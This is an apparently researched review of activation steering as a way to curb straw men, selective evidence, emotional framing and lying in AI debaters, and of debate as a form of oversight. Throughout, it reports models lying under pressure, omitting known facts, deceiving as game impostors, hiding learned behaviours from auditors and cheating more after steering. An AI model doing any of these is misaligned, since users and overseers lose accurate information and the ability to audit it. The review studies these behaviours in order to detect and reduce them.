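K-Steering beat the difference-of-means baseline on six of the ten styles. The straw man scored lowest under both methods, far below the other nine styles' averages of 0.58 and 0.52.

These scores do not count straw men. GPT-4o-mini read one text from before the intervention and one from after it, decided whether the steering had succeeded, and rated the change in style from 0 to 5. If the steered text was incoherent, it counted as a failure with a strength of 0. The final figure is

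score = (average strength / 5) × success rate

The score multiplies the success rate by the average strength, which makes the gap between styles look larger than the gap in success rates. Suppose the judge counts 40% of the texts as successes, gives each a strength of 3, and gives the failures 0. The average strength is 1.2 and the score is (1.2 / 5) × 0.4, or about 0.10, so a score of 0.100 doesn't mean that one straw man in ten disappeared. If the success rate doubles to 80% and the strength of each success stays the same, the score rises to 0.38.

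A low score is also ambiguous. The straw man may have survived, the intervention may have garbled the text, or the original text may have had no straw man to remove.

### Why was the straw man's score so low?

Models may rarely use straw men unless asked to. If the researchers ran the removal test on neutral questions, many of the original texts would have contained no straw man for the judge to mark as removed. But in the paper's sample runs of style steering, the prompt includes an instruction to use the style that the researchers are steering away from. If the removal test worked the same way, rarity cannot explain the score. The intervention would have been working against that instruction, but so would the interventions on the nine other styles.

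Poor labels are a more likely cause. If the straw-man examples mainly share a stock opening, the direction may represent that opening, and removing the direction could leave the exaggeration in place. The judge also had no opponent's speech to consult, so it could not check whether a restatement was accurate and may have found little difference between the two texts.

K-Steering scored less than half as much as ablation on the straw man, possibly because reflection pushed some fair activations the wrong way. But K-Steering did better than ablation on most styles, and the two methods use different directions as well as different operations. To separate the causes, researchers would have to test both ablation and reflection with each kind of direction, and include random directions as a control.

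The score is weak evidence that steering can't remove straw men, because it comes from one small model that did not visibly change when researchers tried to remove a loosely labelled style.

### Replacing one style with another

Steering away from the straw man and towards shifting the burden of proof scored much higher. When Oozeer and colleagues steered Llama at all its layers, K-Steering scored 0.72 and contrastive activation addition scored 0.80. A version of K-Steering with eight small steps scored 0.79.

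These figures are not comparable with 0.100. The researchers tried many steering strengths and reported the best, whereas the reflection has no strength to tune. They also intervened at every layer instead of one. Most importantly, the judge was now looking for an added style as well as a removed one, and an added style is easier to see.

The new style is not necessarily fairer. DebateMix, for example, instructs the model to shift the burden of proof by demanding "an impossibly high standard of proof" from the opponent. A debater could earn a high score by replacing one unfair tactic with another.

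Steering towards empirical grounding would be more useful in a debate. For the pair that replaces straw men with empirical grounding, the best results came from two steps with α at 2.6 or 3.0, while large values of α made the text incoherent and reduced the score to zero. Printed samples for a similar pair, which replaces reductio with empirical grounding, show what a high score can look like:

| Steps | Average strength (0 to 5) | Typical reply |
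|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | Still sets out to take the opposing view to its logical extreme |
| 8 | 4.00 | Acknowledges that the question is complex and offers an overview |
| 10 | 0.60 | Repeats fragments of words |

At eight steps, the replies no longer contain the reductio, but they have also lost most of the argument. Three of the four open by acknowledging that the question is complex, and none of the printed extracts argues firmly for a side. A debater that wrote like this would use no straw men, but it would also give the judge no case for its answer.

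The study's check for side effects would not detect this loss. The researchers tested steered models on multiple-choice knowledge questions. K-Steering left Llama's accuracy unchanged at 57.3%, while contrastive activation addition towards a single tone lowered it to 54.0%. They ran this check only while steering towards conversational tones, and a model can answer multiple-choice questions without defending a position.

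### Misleading with true statements

An informal experiment with Gemma-2-2B, a very small Google model, comes closer to testing selective evidence. A software engineer new to the field looked for a direction for paltering, which means deceiving someone with technically true statements. The engineer wrote five questions about a car with known flaws, such as worn brakes and rusting paint. The model had to answer as an honest mechanic who states flaws clearly in one condition, and as a salesman who presents them as features in the other. The direction was the average difference in activations between the salesman and the mechanic.

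Subtracting the direction at around layer 10 made the model's replies dry and literal, even on other subjects. Asked about a product while playing an enthusiast or a hater, the model reported how many hours the battery lasted. When playing a recruiter instructed to reject and mock every candidate, it gave a strong applicant a more factual assessment. Adding the direction made replies on new subjects theatrical rather than subtly deceptive, and incoherent at higher strengths. The engineer concluded that the direction captured something like performance or subjectivity rather than paltering specifically.

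The evidence is thin. The engineer judged the replies by eye and mostly did not fix the random seed, so another run could give different texts. The only control was a single random direction of the same length, which did not have the same effect. If a share q of all random directions would have reproduced the effect, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all fail to do so is

(1 − q)ⁿ

With one control, there is a 50% chance of seeing no effect even if q = 0.5. If 50 controls all showed no effect, researchers could rule out values of q above about 0.06.

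The experiment is limited as evidence about debate in two ways. First, the user asked directly about the flaw, so the model could disclose it just by answering literally. A debater who selects evidence leaves out facts that nobody has asked about, and a drier tone wouldn't necessarily make it volunteer them. Second, the intervention made the model drop the roles it was playing. Arguing for an assigned side is also a role, so subtracting this direction might make a debater stop defending its side as well as remove its spin.

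### Turning emotional tone up and down

Researchers have studied emotional tone more than any other style, but mostly by adding it. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people who read text from a steered version of Llama-3-8B. Moderate steering made the target emotion noticeably stronger while the text stayed easy to understand. The effect was largest for disgust and fear and very small for surprise. Steering strengths ranged from 0 to 0.35, so the study tested adding fear to neutral text but not subtracting it from frightening text.

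*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) likewise reports that emotion in the output rose with steering strength in three models. Steering too strongly has a drawback. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) compared steering Llama-3.1-8B with giving it instructions and examples.

| Method | Replies showing the target emotion | Fluency (1 to 5) |
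|---|---|---|
| Instructions with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 |
| Steering two middle layers | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Steering all layers strongly | 92.4% | 2.4 |

Steering gave finer control over intensity, but a well-written prompt produced more emotion and more fluent text than moderate steering did. Researchers trying to suppress emotional framing should therefore also test telling the debater to avoid it.

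The K-Steering study has the closest thing to a test of suppressing emotional tone. Alongside DebateMix, Oozeer and colleagues built ToneBank, a set of 1,184 everyday questions that a model can answer in different tones. Removing the empathetic tone scored 0.79 with both K-Steering and difference-of-means ablation, nearly eight times K-Steering's score for removing the straw man. Warmth probably shows in a few sentences, without comparison to an opponent's speech, so a judge can easily see when it is gone.

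The tone that replaces the emotion also matters. When the researchers steered away from empathy and towards an expert tone, one reply about life after therapy offered "empirical, evidence-based, and evidence-driven principles". Empty technical language like this was one of the manipulations in the detective-story debates.

*Beacon* (2025) reports a similar substitution in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of a sound answer. Steering Qwen 2.5 7B reduced "emotional framing" from 7 of 15 failures (47%) to 2 of 11 (18%), while hedged agreement rose from 4 (27%) to 7 (64%). The test had 45 questions, so these changes involve only a few answers. The model also chose between two answers, so the test does not show how it would have worded its own.

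The most careful removal experiment concerns how models read emotion. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for eight emotions, including joy, anger and fear, from two small Qwen models. They removed the space spanned by these directions and compared the result with removing 50 random spaces, adjusted so that the activations changed by about the same amount. Removing the emotion space lowered the models' accuracy at telling positive tweets from negative ones by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing the random spaces did. On film reviews, the extra loss was 0.7 and 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

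In this task, emotion directions affected a model's judgments only slightly more than random directions did. The experiment didn't measure the tone of anything the models wrote.

### Vices without a direct test

Nobody appears to have tested whether steering can suppress the selective use of evidence in a debate. Researchers could test this with the warehouse case by giving the prosecutor the whole file and counting how often it cites the door record without the report of the missing pass, with and without steering. They would also have to check that the prosecutor still makes its best fair points, because steering could lower the count just by making it stop mentioning the door record.

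No study directly tests steering against emotional framing either. The studies of tone all raise or lower emotion regardless of whether the facts justify it. A proper test would use both disputes about the injured guard. Steering should remove the injuries from the prosecutor's speech about the clock, but remove only exaggerations of the injuries from the speech about how serious the attack was. A vector that only lowers emotion would probably fail in the second dispute.

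The K-Steering experiment partly tested whether steering can remove straw men, but not against a real opponent. Researchers could repeat it with an opponent's speech in the prompt and have people compare each restatement with the original. They would need to count lost rebuttals as well as removed straw men, since the sample runs suggest that steering can remove both.

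## Does steering a model towards honesty stop it from misleading, and at what cost?

Steering a model towards honesty can make it lie much less often, but there is little evidence that it stops the model from misleading people with true statements. Steering can also make the model worse at other tasks, and prompting or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) has done better in most comparisons so far.

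### One honesty direction or several?

A single honesty direction would be simpler than separate vectors for straw men, selective evidence and emotional framing. Researchers can get honest and dishonest examples by changing a model's instructions, so they avoid much of the difficult labelling. The direction might also suppress unfair tactics that nobody has thought to label.

Steering a debater towards honesty would stop it from arguing unfairly only if the model represents unfair arguments similarly to lies. It might represent a deliberate straw man that way, because the debater is saying something about its opponent that it knows to be false. Emotional framing need not involve any statement that the debater disbelieves.

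*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that white lies, malicious lies, lies by omission and lies by commission (stating something false) are separable in a model's activations, and that different steering directions control them. A vector built from outright lies might therefore do little to stop a prosecutor from leaving out the missing pass. But the separation is probably incomplete, since Natarajan and colleagues found that probe scores for partial truths tended to rise and fall with scores for overt lies.

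The same paper tested steering in longer conversations, including some where the model played a salesperson. With steering, the model could be more honest without achieving less, and its scores on standard benchmarks did not fall. This is encouraging for debate, where a fair debater still has to make its case. But a salesperson has no opponent to misrepresent, so this setting is closer to consultancy than to debate.

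### Steering only the tokens that look dishonest

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token, even where nothing is wrong. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods that check each token before steering, using Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. Both models are larger than most of those in the steering experiments described so far.

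To find the honesty direction, the researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each question twice, with instructions that differed only in the ending, which told it either to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers then trained a linear probe to separate the activations from the two sets of answers. The probe's weights, scaled to length one, give the honesty direction u, and its boundary gives a threshold m.

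A token's position along the honesty direction is ρ = h·u. If ρ is below m, the token is on the dishonest side. The three methods are:

uniform steering: h′ = h + αv, for every token

target steering: h′ = h + (s − ρ)u, only if ρ < m

mirror steering: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)u, only if ρ < m

In uniform steering, v is u multiplied by the distance between the honest and dishonest averages. In target steering, s = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the honest examples' positions. Mirror steering with α = 1 moves a token as far above the boundary as it was below it.

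Suppose the boundary is at 2 and the honest examples average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Uniform steering adds 2. Target steering uses α = 2, which sets s to 5, and mirror steering uses α = 1.

| Starting position | After uniform | After target | After mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Uniform steering moves the first token even though it was already on the honest side, and leaves the third on the dishonest side. Target steering moves both dishonest tokens to the same place, while mirror steering moves the nearly honest one only slightly. The check also prevents fair activations from being pushed the wrong way, which can happen with K-Steering's reflection.

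These methods are selective, but the changes they make are large. On Llama, target steering worked best at α = 36, which puts the target 36 standard deviations above the honest average. However, the standard deviation (σ) is calculated from averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens. Mirror steering worked best at α = 4, which moves a token seven times as far above the boundary as it was below it.

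### How much more honest did the models become?

Herbster and colleagues first tested 112 new scenarios of the same type. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 on how fully they disclosed the mistake, so leaving it out counted as dishonest. Llama scored 93 with honest instructions and 24 with dishonest ones. Under dishonest instructions, steering raised the score to 75 with the uniform method, 77 with the target method and 62 with the mirror method.

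They then applied the same honesty direction in four other settings:

- MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure.
- Among Us, a game in which two impostors hide among a crew and try to avoid suspicion. The researchers steered only the impostors.
- AuditBench, in which an AI investigator tries to discover a behaviour that another model has learned to hide. Steering is one of the investigator's tools.
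- A version of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial data.

| Setting (Llama-3.3-70B) | No steering | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us games won by the crew | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench hidden behaviours found | 42–44% | 83–91% | 83–91% |
| MASK honesty score of the misaligned model | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

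The AuditBench range covers both methods and two groups of models. Qwen's MASK scores also rose, from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%, and its impostors lost more games when steered.

Among Us is the closest of the four to debate because the impostors lie to win. The crew's win rate is only an indirect measure of honesty, though, since an impostor that plays badly also loses. Herbster and colleagues say that bad play doesn't explain the crew's wins, because target and mirror steering restore honesty "without measurable capability loss". But in their own benchmarks, target steering lowered Llama's score on a test of general knowledge by about 16 percentage points. Mirror steering lowered it by only about 3, so the crew's rise from 49% to 80% with mirror steering is better evidence of honesty than the rise to 95% with target steering.

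In the misaligned model, steering restored honesty scores much more than other behaviour. It raised the model's MASK score well above the original model's 56.3%. Its share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, but the original model had given none.

### What does MASK measure?

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models contradict their own beliefs. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model answers neutral questions about the fact several times to establish what it believes. It also receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something else, such as a request for a press statement. Ren and colleagues selected prompts that encourage a lie without explicitly asking for one, although Herbster and colleagues describe the models in MASK as being instructed to be dishonest.

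The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. The honesty score is the share of examples in which it does not lie:

honesty score = 1 − P(lie)

Evasive answers therefore raise the model's honesty score, as do cases where it has no consistent belief. In Ren and colleagues' results, Llama-3.3-70B was openly honest in 24.7% of cases and lied in 44.9%, so its honesty score was 55.1%. Herbster and colleagues' starting score was similar, at 53.6%, which suggests they also counted evasion as honesty.

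The rise to 81.2% means that lies fell from 46.4% of cases to 18.8%, a reduction of about 60%. This is a large improvement, but the score doesn't distinguish honest answers from evasions, so a debater that dodged every awkward question could get a perfect score.

MASK is also the wrong test for selective evidence and emotional framing. Ren and colleagues chose to measure false statements, not omissions, and they avoided questions of opinion. Under MASK, the prosecutor who cites the door record without mentioning the missing pass would count as honest, and so would the prosecutor who answers a point about a clock by describing the bleeding guard.

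Steering might still discourage straw men that state something false about the opponent. But a higher MASK score is not evidence of this, because MASK has no opponents whose positions the model could misrepresent.

### Does honesty steering prevent omissions?

Herbster and colleagues' own scenarios are better evidence on omission. In one test, the model played an agent responsible for a serious failure, sometimes based on a real scandal such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and was instructed to admit as little as possible. Over five turns, a simulated user asked about one hidden aspect at a time and pressed harder when the model left something out. All three steering methods brought the model's honesty close to that of a model instructed to be honest.

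The user in this test knew what to ask, but a debate judge who has not seen the evidence usually doesn't. An opponent with the same file could ask whether the pass was missing. Steering might therefore help most in formats where debaters question each other, and least in consultancy, where no opponent can point out what the model has left out.

Much of the effect came from steering the prompt as well as the reply. Under dishonest instructions, Llama's honesty score was between 62 and 77 when the researchers steered both, but between 38 and 42 when they steered only the reply. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the dishonest instruction before the model starts to answer.

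In a debate, the prompt contains the debater's assigned side and its opponent's speeches. Steering those tokens might weaken the debater's commitment to its side, or change how it interprets its opponent, without making its arguments fairer. The token check may not prevent this, because if the probe classifies an assigned side as dishonest, as it may have done with the Boeing spokesperson's role, most of the debater's tokens could fall below the boundary and the method would steer nearly all of them.

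### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Herbster and colleagues' results suggest that prompting works better than steering when developers control the instructions. Changing the ending of the prompt from "deflect" to "report truthfully" gave Llama an honesty score of 93, while the best steering method reached 77 with the dishonest instruction left in place. Steering is meant for cases where the instructions are malicious or the model ignores them. The developers of a debate write the prompts, so they should try asking for honesty first. Steering would become more useful if debaters trained to win learned to ignore that request.

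In earlier work on MASK, Ren and colleagues tested two ways to make models more honest, and neither was better on both models. Adding a request for honesty to the prompt raised the honesty score by 12.2 percentage points on Llama-2-7B and 8.8 on Llama-2-13B. Training small additions to the model that moved its activations towards honesty raised the score by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. Neither method came close to eliminating lies.

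In a larger comparison, Anthropic researchers tested ways of making 32 dishonest models more honest (*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, November 2025). Steering vectors did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%, according to the summary in *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*.

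Herbster and colleagues report that their steering reduced lies on MASK by 60%, compared with only about 15% in the Anthropic study. They argue that theirs works better because they used more suitable examples and searched every layer for the best place to intervene. Their results support part of this explanation. Uniform steering with their honesty direction reached 77.1% on MASK, more than mirror steering and only 4 points less than target steering, so most of the improvement must come from the direction and the layer, not from selecting tokens.

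The AuditBench results also suggest that the choice of direction matters. With the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool, the investigator found only 35–39% of hidden behaviours, fewer than without steering. But Herbster and colleagues changed the examples and the steering method together, and they did not compare their approach with honesty fine-tuning. Their results justify repeating the comparison with fine-tuning, but they don't show that steering would do better.

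A study of political censorship is more relevant to selective evidence because it counts what models leave out. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers then checked which of more than 1,500 facts each answer mentioned or contradicted. The models knew many of the relevant facts but often denied or omitted them.

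Activation steering was not among the most reliable methods, which included prompts containing earlier examples and fine-tuning on general honesty data. Across ten answers to each question, the smaller model correctly stated 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% afterwards. The training examples did not cover the censored subjects, so the model must have already known these facts.

The choice of layer probably doesn't explain why steering worked less well for Casademunt and colleagues. They tried only two depths, halfway and three-quarters of the way through the model, but halfway was the best depth for the Qwen model in Herbster and colleagues' study. The examples Casademunt and colleagues used may have been less suitable, or censorship may be harder to steer against than an instruction to deflect.

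It is also unclear whether fine-tuning taught the models to be honest. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made them more truthful, though less than the honesty data did. Adding unrelated conversations to the prompt helped too. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some methods work by disrupting the model's ability to hide information. Fine-tuning a debater might similarly disrupt habits it had learned in order to win, but further training to win could bring them back.

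### How much ability does steering cost?

MMLU, the knowledge test on which target steering did badly, is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Comparing Llama's MMLU and MASK scores shows how much ability Llama lost with each method for the honesty it gained.

| Method | MASK honesty score | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Uniform | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Target | 81.2% | 65.8% |
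| Mirror | 75.5% | 78.9% |

Mirror steering achieved 79% of target steering's gain on MASK for 20% of its loss on MMLU:

(75.5 − 53.6) / (81.2 − 53.6) ≈ 0.79

(82.2 − 78.9) / (82.2 − 65.8) ≈ 0.20

Target steering did so much damage because many tokens in ordinary questions fell below the honesty boundary. The method moved them all the way to its distant target, although they had nothing to do with lying. Mirror steering moved tokens near the boundary only a little. On Qwen, target steering lowered MMLU by only about 0.6 points, so the loss depends on where each model's ordinary text lies relative to the boundary. For debates, researchers would have to check where fair speeches on both sides lie.

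Other kinds of steering also have side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced SteerScope, a set of 15 measures for comparing steering methods, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two small Gemma-2 models. They used each method to try to make the models express a chosen concept, and measured changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other properties.

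No activation method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall. This table gives results for the smaller model on English prompts, with each column on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
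| Learned vector, strength varies by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The learned vector produced the largest gain, but it made the model's replies much less relevant to the question. Difference of means, a simple method used in many honesty experiments, did worse than the prompt in every column. Losing relevance could be especially harmful in a debate, where a rebuttal has to address the opponent's point.

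Yang and colleagues did not test honesty, and adding a concept to a reply differs from removing a habit of lying. Prompting can easily get a cooperative model to mention something, but it may do less to change a model that has learned to deceive. The result is therefore better evidence about changing a debater's style than about correcting a dishonest debater.

### What else changes when a model becomes more honest?

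A steered model can argue worse even if its score on a knowledge test such as MMLU doesn't fall. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish damage to fluency and unrelated abilities from damage to behaviours closely related to the one being steered. For an honesty vector, the related behaviours would include disagreeing firmly, defending an assigned side and drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence, none of which MMLU tests.

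Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured such effects across 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered one behaviour at a time at five strengths, and another model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. They then fitted a straight line for each pair of behaviours:

side effect = slope × range of steering strengths

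For example, if the politeness score rises by 0.1 for each unit of steering towards caution and the usable range is two units wide, the side effect on politeness is 0.2. Because the researchers set each range so that the text did not break down, these changes occurred in otherwise normal replies.

Steering had a statistically significant side effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A few significant effects were larger than one point.

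In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Using the uncertainty vector to stop a debater from overstating its case might therefore make it leave out more evidence. Steering towards thoroughness might work better, at least in that model.

Comparing the vectors would not have predicted this problem. The similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict opposite effects. The best similarity measure explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. A method that modelled how a change spreads through later layers did better. In 68–78% of cases, it correctly predicted whether a large side effect would be an increase or a decrease.

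About 64% of the variation in side effects followed a single pattern, in which replies became more elaborate or more terse. This could confound a debate experiment, since longer speeches had the largest estimated effect on human judges in the detective-story debates. If honesty steering made a debater terser, judges might vote for it less often for reasons unrelated to honesty. Researchers would need to compare steered and unsteered speeches of similar length and detail, or use other vectors that change elaboration by the same amount as a comparison.

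Steering with several vectors at once could make side effects harder to control. Separate vectors for straw men, selective evidence and emotional framing would each have their own side effects, which might add together or partly cancel. This is a practical reason to use a single honesty direction, even if it misses some unfair arguments.

Emotional framing is also difficult because steering a model's emotional state is different from changing the emotional content of its arguments. In one small experiment, steering a model towards calm and confidence raised its cheating rate from 26% to 44%. If the same happened in a debater, its speeches could sound more measured while its arguments became less fair. A judge might then trust it more, because the calm tone would make the unfairness harder to notice.

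## Would suppressing unfair arguments make debate a better form of oversight?

Suppressing unfair arguments would improve a judge's verdicts if those arguments help the wrong side more than the right one, and if the debaters can still find and explain real errors. Nobody appears to have tested this by steering the debaters in live debates and measuring how often the judge is right.

The closest experiments each lack part of that test. Oozeer and colleagues steered debating styles in single replies, with no opponent and no verdict. In an October 2026 debate experiment, Carro and colleagues changed the activations of the judges rather than the debaters. They limited how far the activations of three small open models could move along a chosen direction, to give each judge a true or false belief about the topic. Debate did not significantly improve any model's accuracy. Judges given true beliefs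 became 16 to 19 percentage points less accurate after the debate, mostly because of one model, while those given false beliefs stayed about as accurate on average. Researchers could intervene on debaters in a similar way, but these results don't predict how that would affect verdicts.

### A simple model of the verdict

Without a direct test, a simple model can at least separate the conditions under which suppression would help:

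log-odds that the correct side wins = e + r(correct) − r(wrong)

The log-odds of a probability P are ln(P / (1 − P)). Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and log-odds of 1 mean about 73%. The sigmoid function converts log-odds back into a probability.

The evidence advantage, e, is the log-odds the correct side would have if both debaters argued fairly. It depends on the facts, on how well the debaters find and explain them, and on how well the judge assesses them. The two r terms are what each side gains from unfair arguments. Real speeches don't divide neatly into these terms, since a vivid fact can be both evidence and rhetoric.

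Models of this form are common. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the Elo system from chess, in which a rating gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or log-odds of about 2.3. The equation that Liu and colleagues fitted to their detective-story debates also adds log-odds, so their results give a rough estimate of r. In an even debate, their shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulating side equals about 0.35 in log-odds.

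How much this matters depends on how close the debate is. Losing 0.35 in log-odds takes a side from 50% to 41%, but only from 95% to 93%. Liu and colleagues deliberately made their debates close by pairing the culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Unfair arguments would probably change fewer verdicts when the evidence strongly favors one side.

### Four cases

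Suppose e is 1, so the correct side would win 73.1% of fair debates. In the table, a side's unfair arguments are worth either 0.35 or 0.70.

| Case | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides gain 0.35, and both lose it | 1 + 0.35 − 0.35 = 1 (73.1%) | 1 (73.1%) |
| The wrong side gains 0.7 and the correct side 0.35, and both lose it | 1 + 0.35 − 0.7 = 0.65 (65.7%) | 1 (73.1%) |
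| Both sides gain 0.35, but only the wrong side loses it | 1 (73.1%) | 1 + 0.35 = 1.35 (79.4%) |
| Both sides gain 0.35, but only the correct side loses it | 1 (73.1%) | 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 (65.7%) |
| The wrong side gains 0.7 and the correct side 0.35, both lose it, and e falls to 0.5 | 0.65 (65.7%) | 0.5 (62.2%) |

If both debaters gain equally from unfair arguments, the gains cancel, and suppressing those arguments on both sides leaves the judge right just as often. Something like this may have happened in one of Engels and colleagues' tests, which used questions about common misconceptions. Judges did better as their general ability rose, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. We would expect this if each debater's extra skill offset the other's.

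Suppression helps most if rhetoric helps the wrong side more than the right one, and here it raises accuracy by more than 7 points. This case is plausible because a debater with weak evidence has more reason to rely on rhetoric. But nobody has measured whether rhetoric does help the wrong side more. Liu and colleagues manipulated each side equally often and estimated one effect for both. There is also evidence against it, since debaters optimised for persuasiveness in earlier experiments favoured the correct side. If some of that persuasiveness came from unfair arguments, suppressing them could make verdicts worse.

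A side can also lose by arguing unfairly. Michael and colleagues describe a debate in which the person defending the correct answer lied about the story and lost because the opponent pointed out the lie. In the model, r(correct) was negative in this debate, and an intervention that prevented the lie might have led to a correct verdict.

Suppressing unfair arguments only on the wrong side would be ideal, but an overseer who knew which side was wrong wouldn't need a debate. If the intervention affects either side at random, average accuracy in the example is 72.6%, slightly worse than with no intervention. The bigger problem is that individual verdicts then depend on which debater the intervention affected.

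An intervention could easily weaken one side more than the other by accident. A probe might detect exaggeration but miss omissions, so a debater who exaggerates would lose its advantage while one who omits facts would keep it. False alarms could have the same effect if the probe flags descriptions of injuries and only one side has to give them. Researchers would therefore need to measure how much the intervention changes each side's speeches, as well as the average effect on both.

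**Suppression that also lowers e.** The last row of the table combines the benefit of the second case with a loss of useful argument. If suppression removes all unfair arguments, it helps only when

fall in e < r(wrong) − r(correct)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.35. If e fell from 1 to 0.8, accuracy would still rise, from 65.7% to 69.0%. If e fell to 0.5, the damage to honest argument would outweigh the benefit. This case may be the most realistic, since steering often has side effects on other abilities and behaviours.

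### Would a steered critic still help the judge?

Elasky and colleagues' results show more concretely what a fall in e would involve. They tested a proposer and a critic on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A computer could check the answers, and the judge could see both the problem and the proposed solution.

The score is macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 on correct solutions and its F1 on incorrect ones. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked through the evidence itself.

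| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

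Only the first three gains are statistically significant. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the first gain to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate.

The researchers hypothesize that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge or less than one point better. With only five pairs, the researchers cannot separate the effects of the two conditions from each other or from the effect of general ability.

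Steering could break the first condition by making the critic worse at recognising errors. In the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's opening statement ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score, so a less accurate critic would probably make the judge less accurate too. A 7-point drop in the critic's score could cancel most of the safer estimate for the first pair. Some methods of honesty steering lowered Llama's score on a general knowledge test by more than that, although such a test measures something different.

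A critic that objected less readily would also weaken debate's main benefit. In the successful pairs, debate lowered judges' acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points and left their rejection rate for correct solutions about the same. When developers use verdicts as rewards, accepting a wrong solution teaches the model a mistake. Before running any debates, researchers could check whether steering weakens the critic by asking it to classify solutions with and without steering and comparing its scores with the judge's.

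Steering the debaters seems less likely to make a judge check their claims. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge mostly stopped checking once a critic appeared, and summarised the critic's argument as if it were testimony. The format did not require the critic to argue unfairly. Making the critic sound calmer and more balanced might even encourage the judge to take its word.

Checking claims isn't enough if the judge checks the wrong ones. In an informal experiment, *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated questions about invented worlds. The judge could not read the descriptions of those worlds but could ask another model to check whether a limited number of statements were true. The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won.

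| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

In about 80% of the cases where checking led the smaller judge to the wrong answer, the judge had confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the wrong side and then trusted that side's argument. The larger judge's new mistakes came more often from the fact-checking model, which sometimes answered "no" when the text didn't contain the answer. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. A fair-minded debater can also make true but irrelevant statements, so removing straw men and emotional language would not prevent the first kind of error.

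### What if a debater must defend a false answer?

Experiments often assign one debater the wrong answer, and honesty steering might make that debater concede. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) instructs its debaters that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

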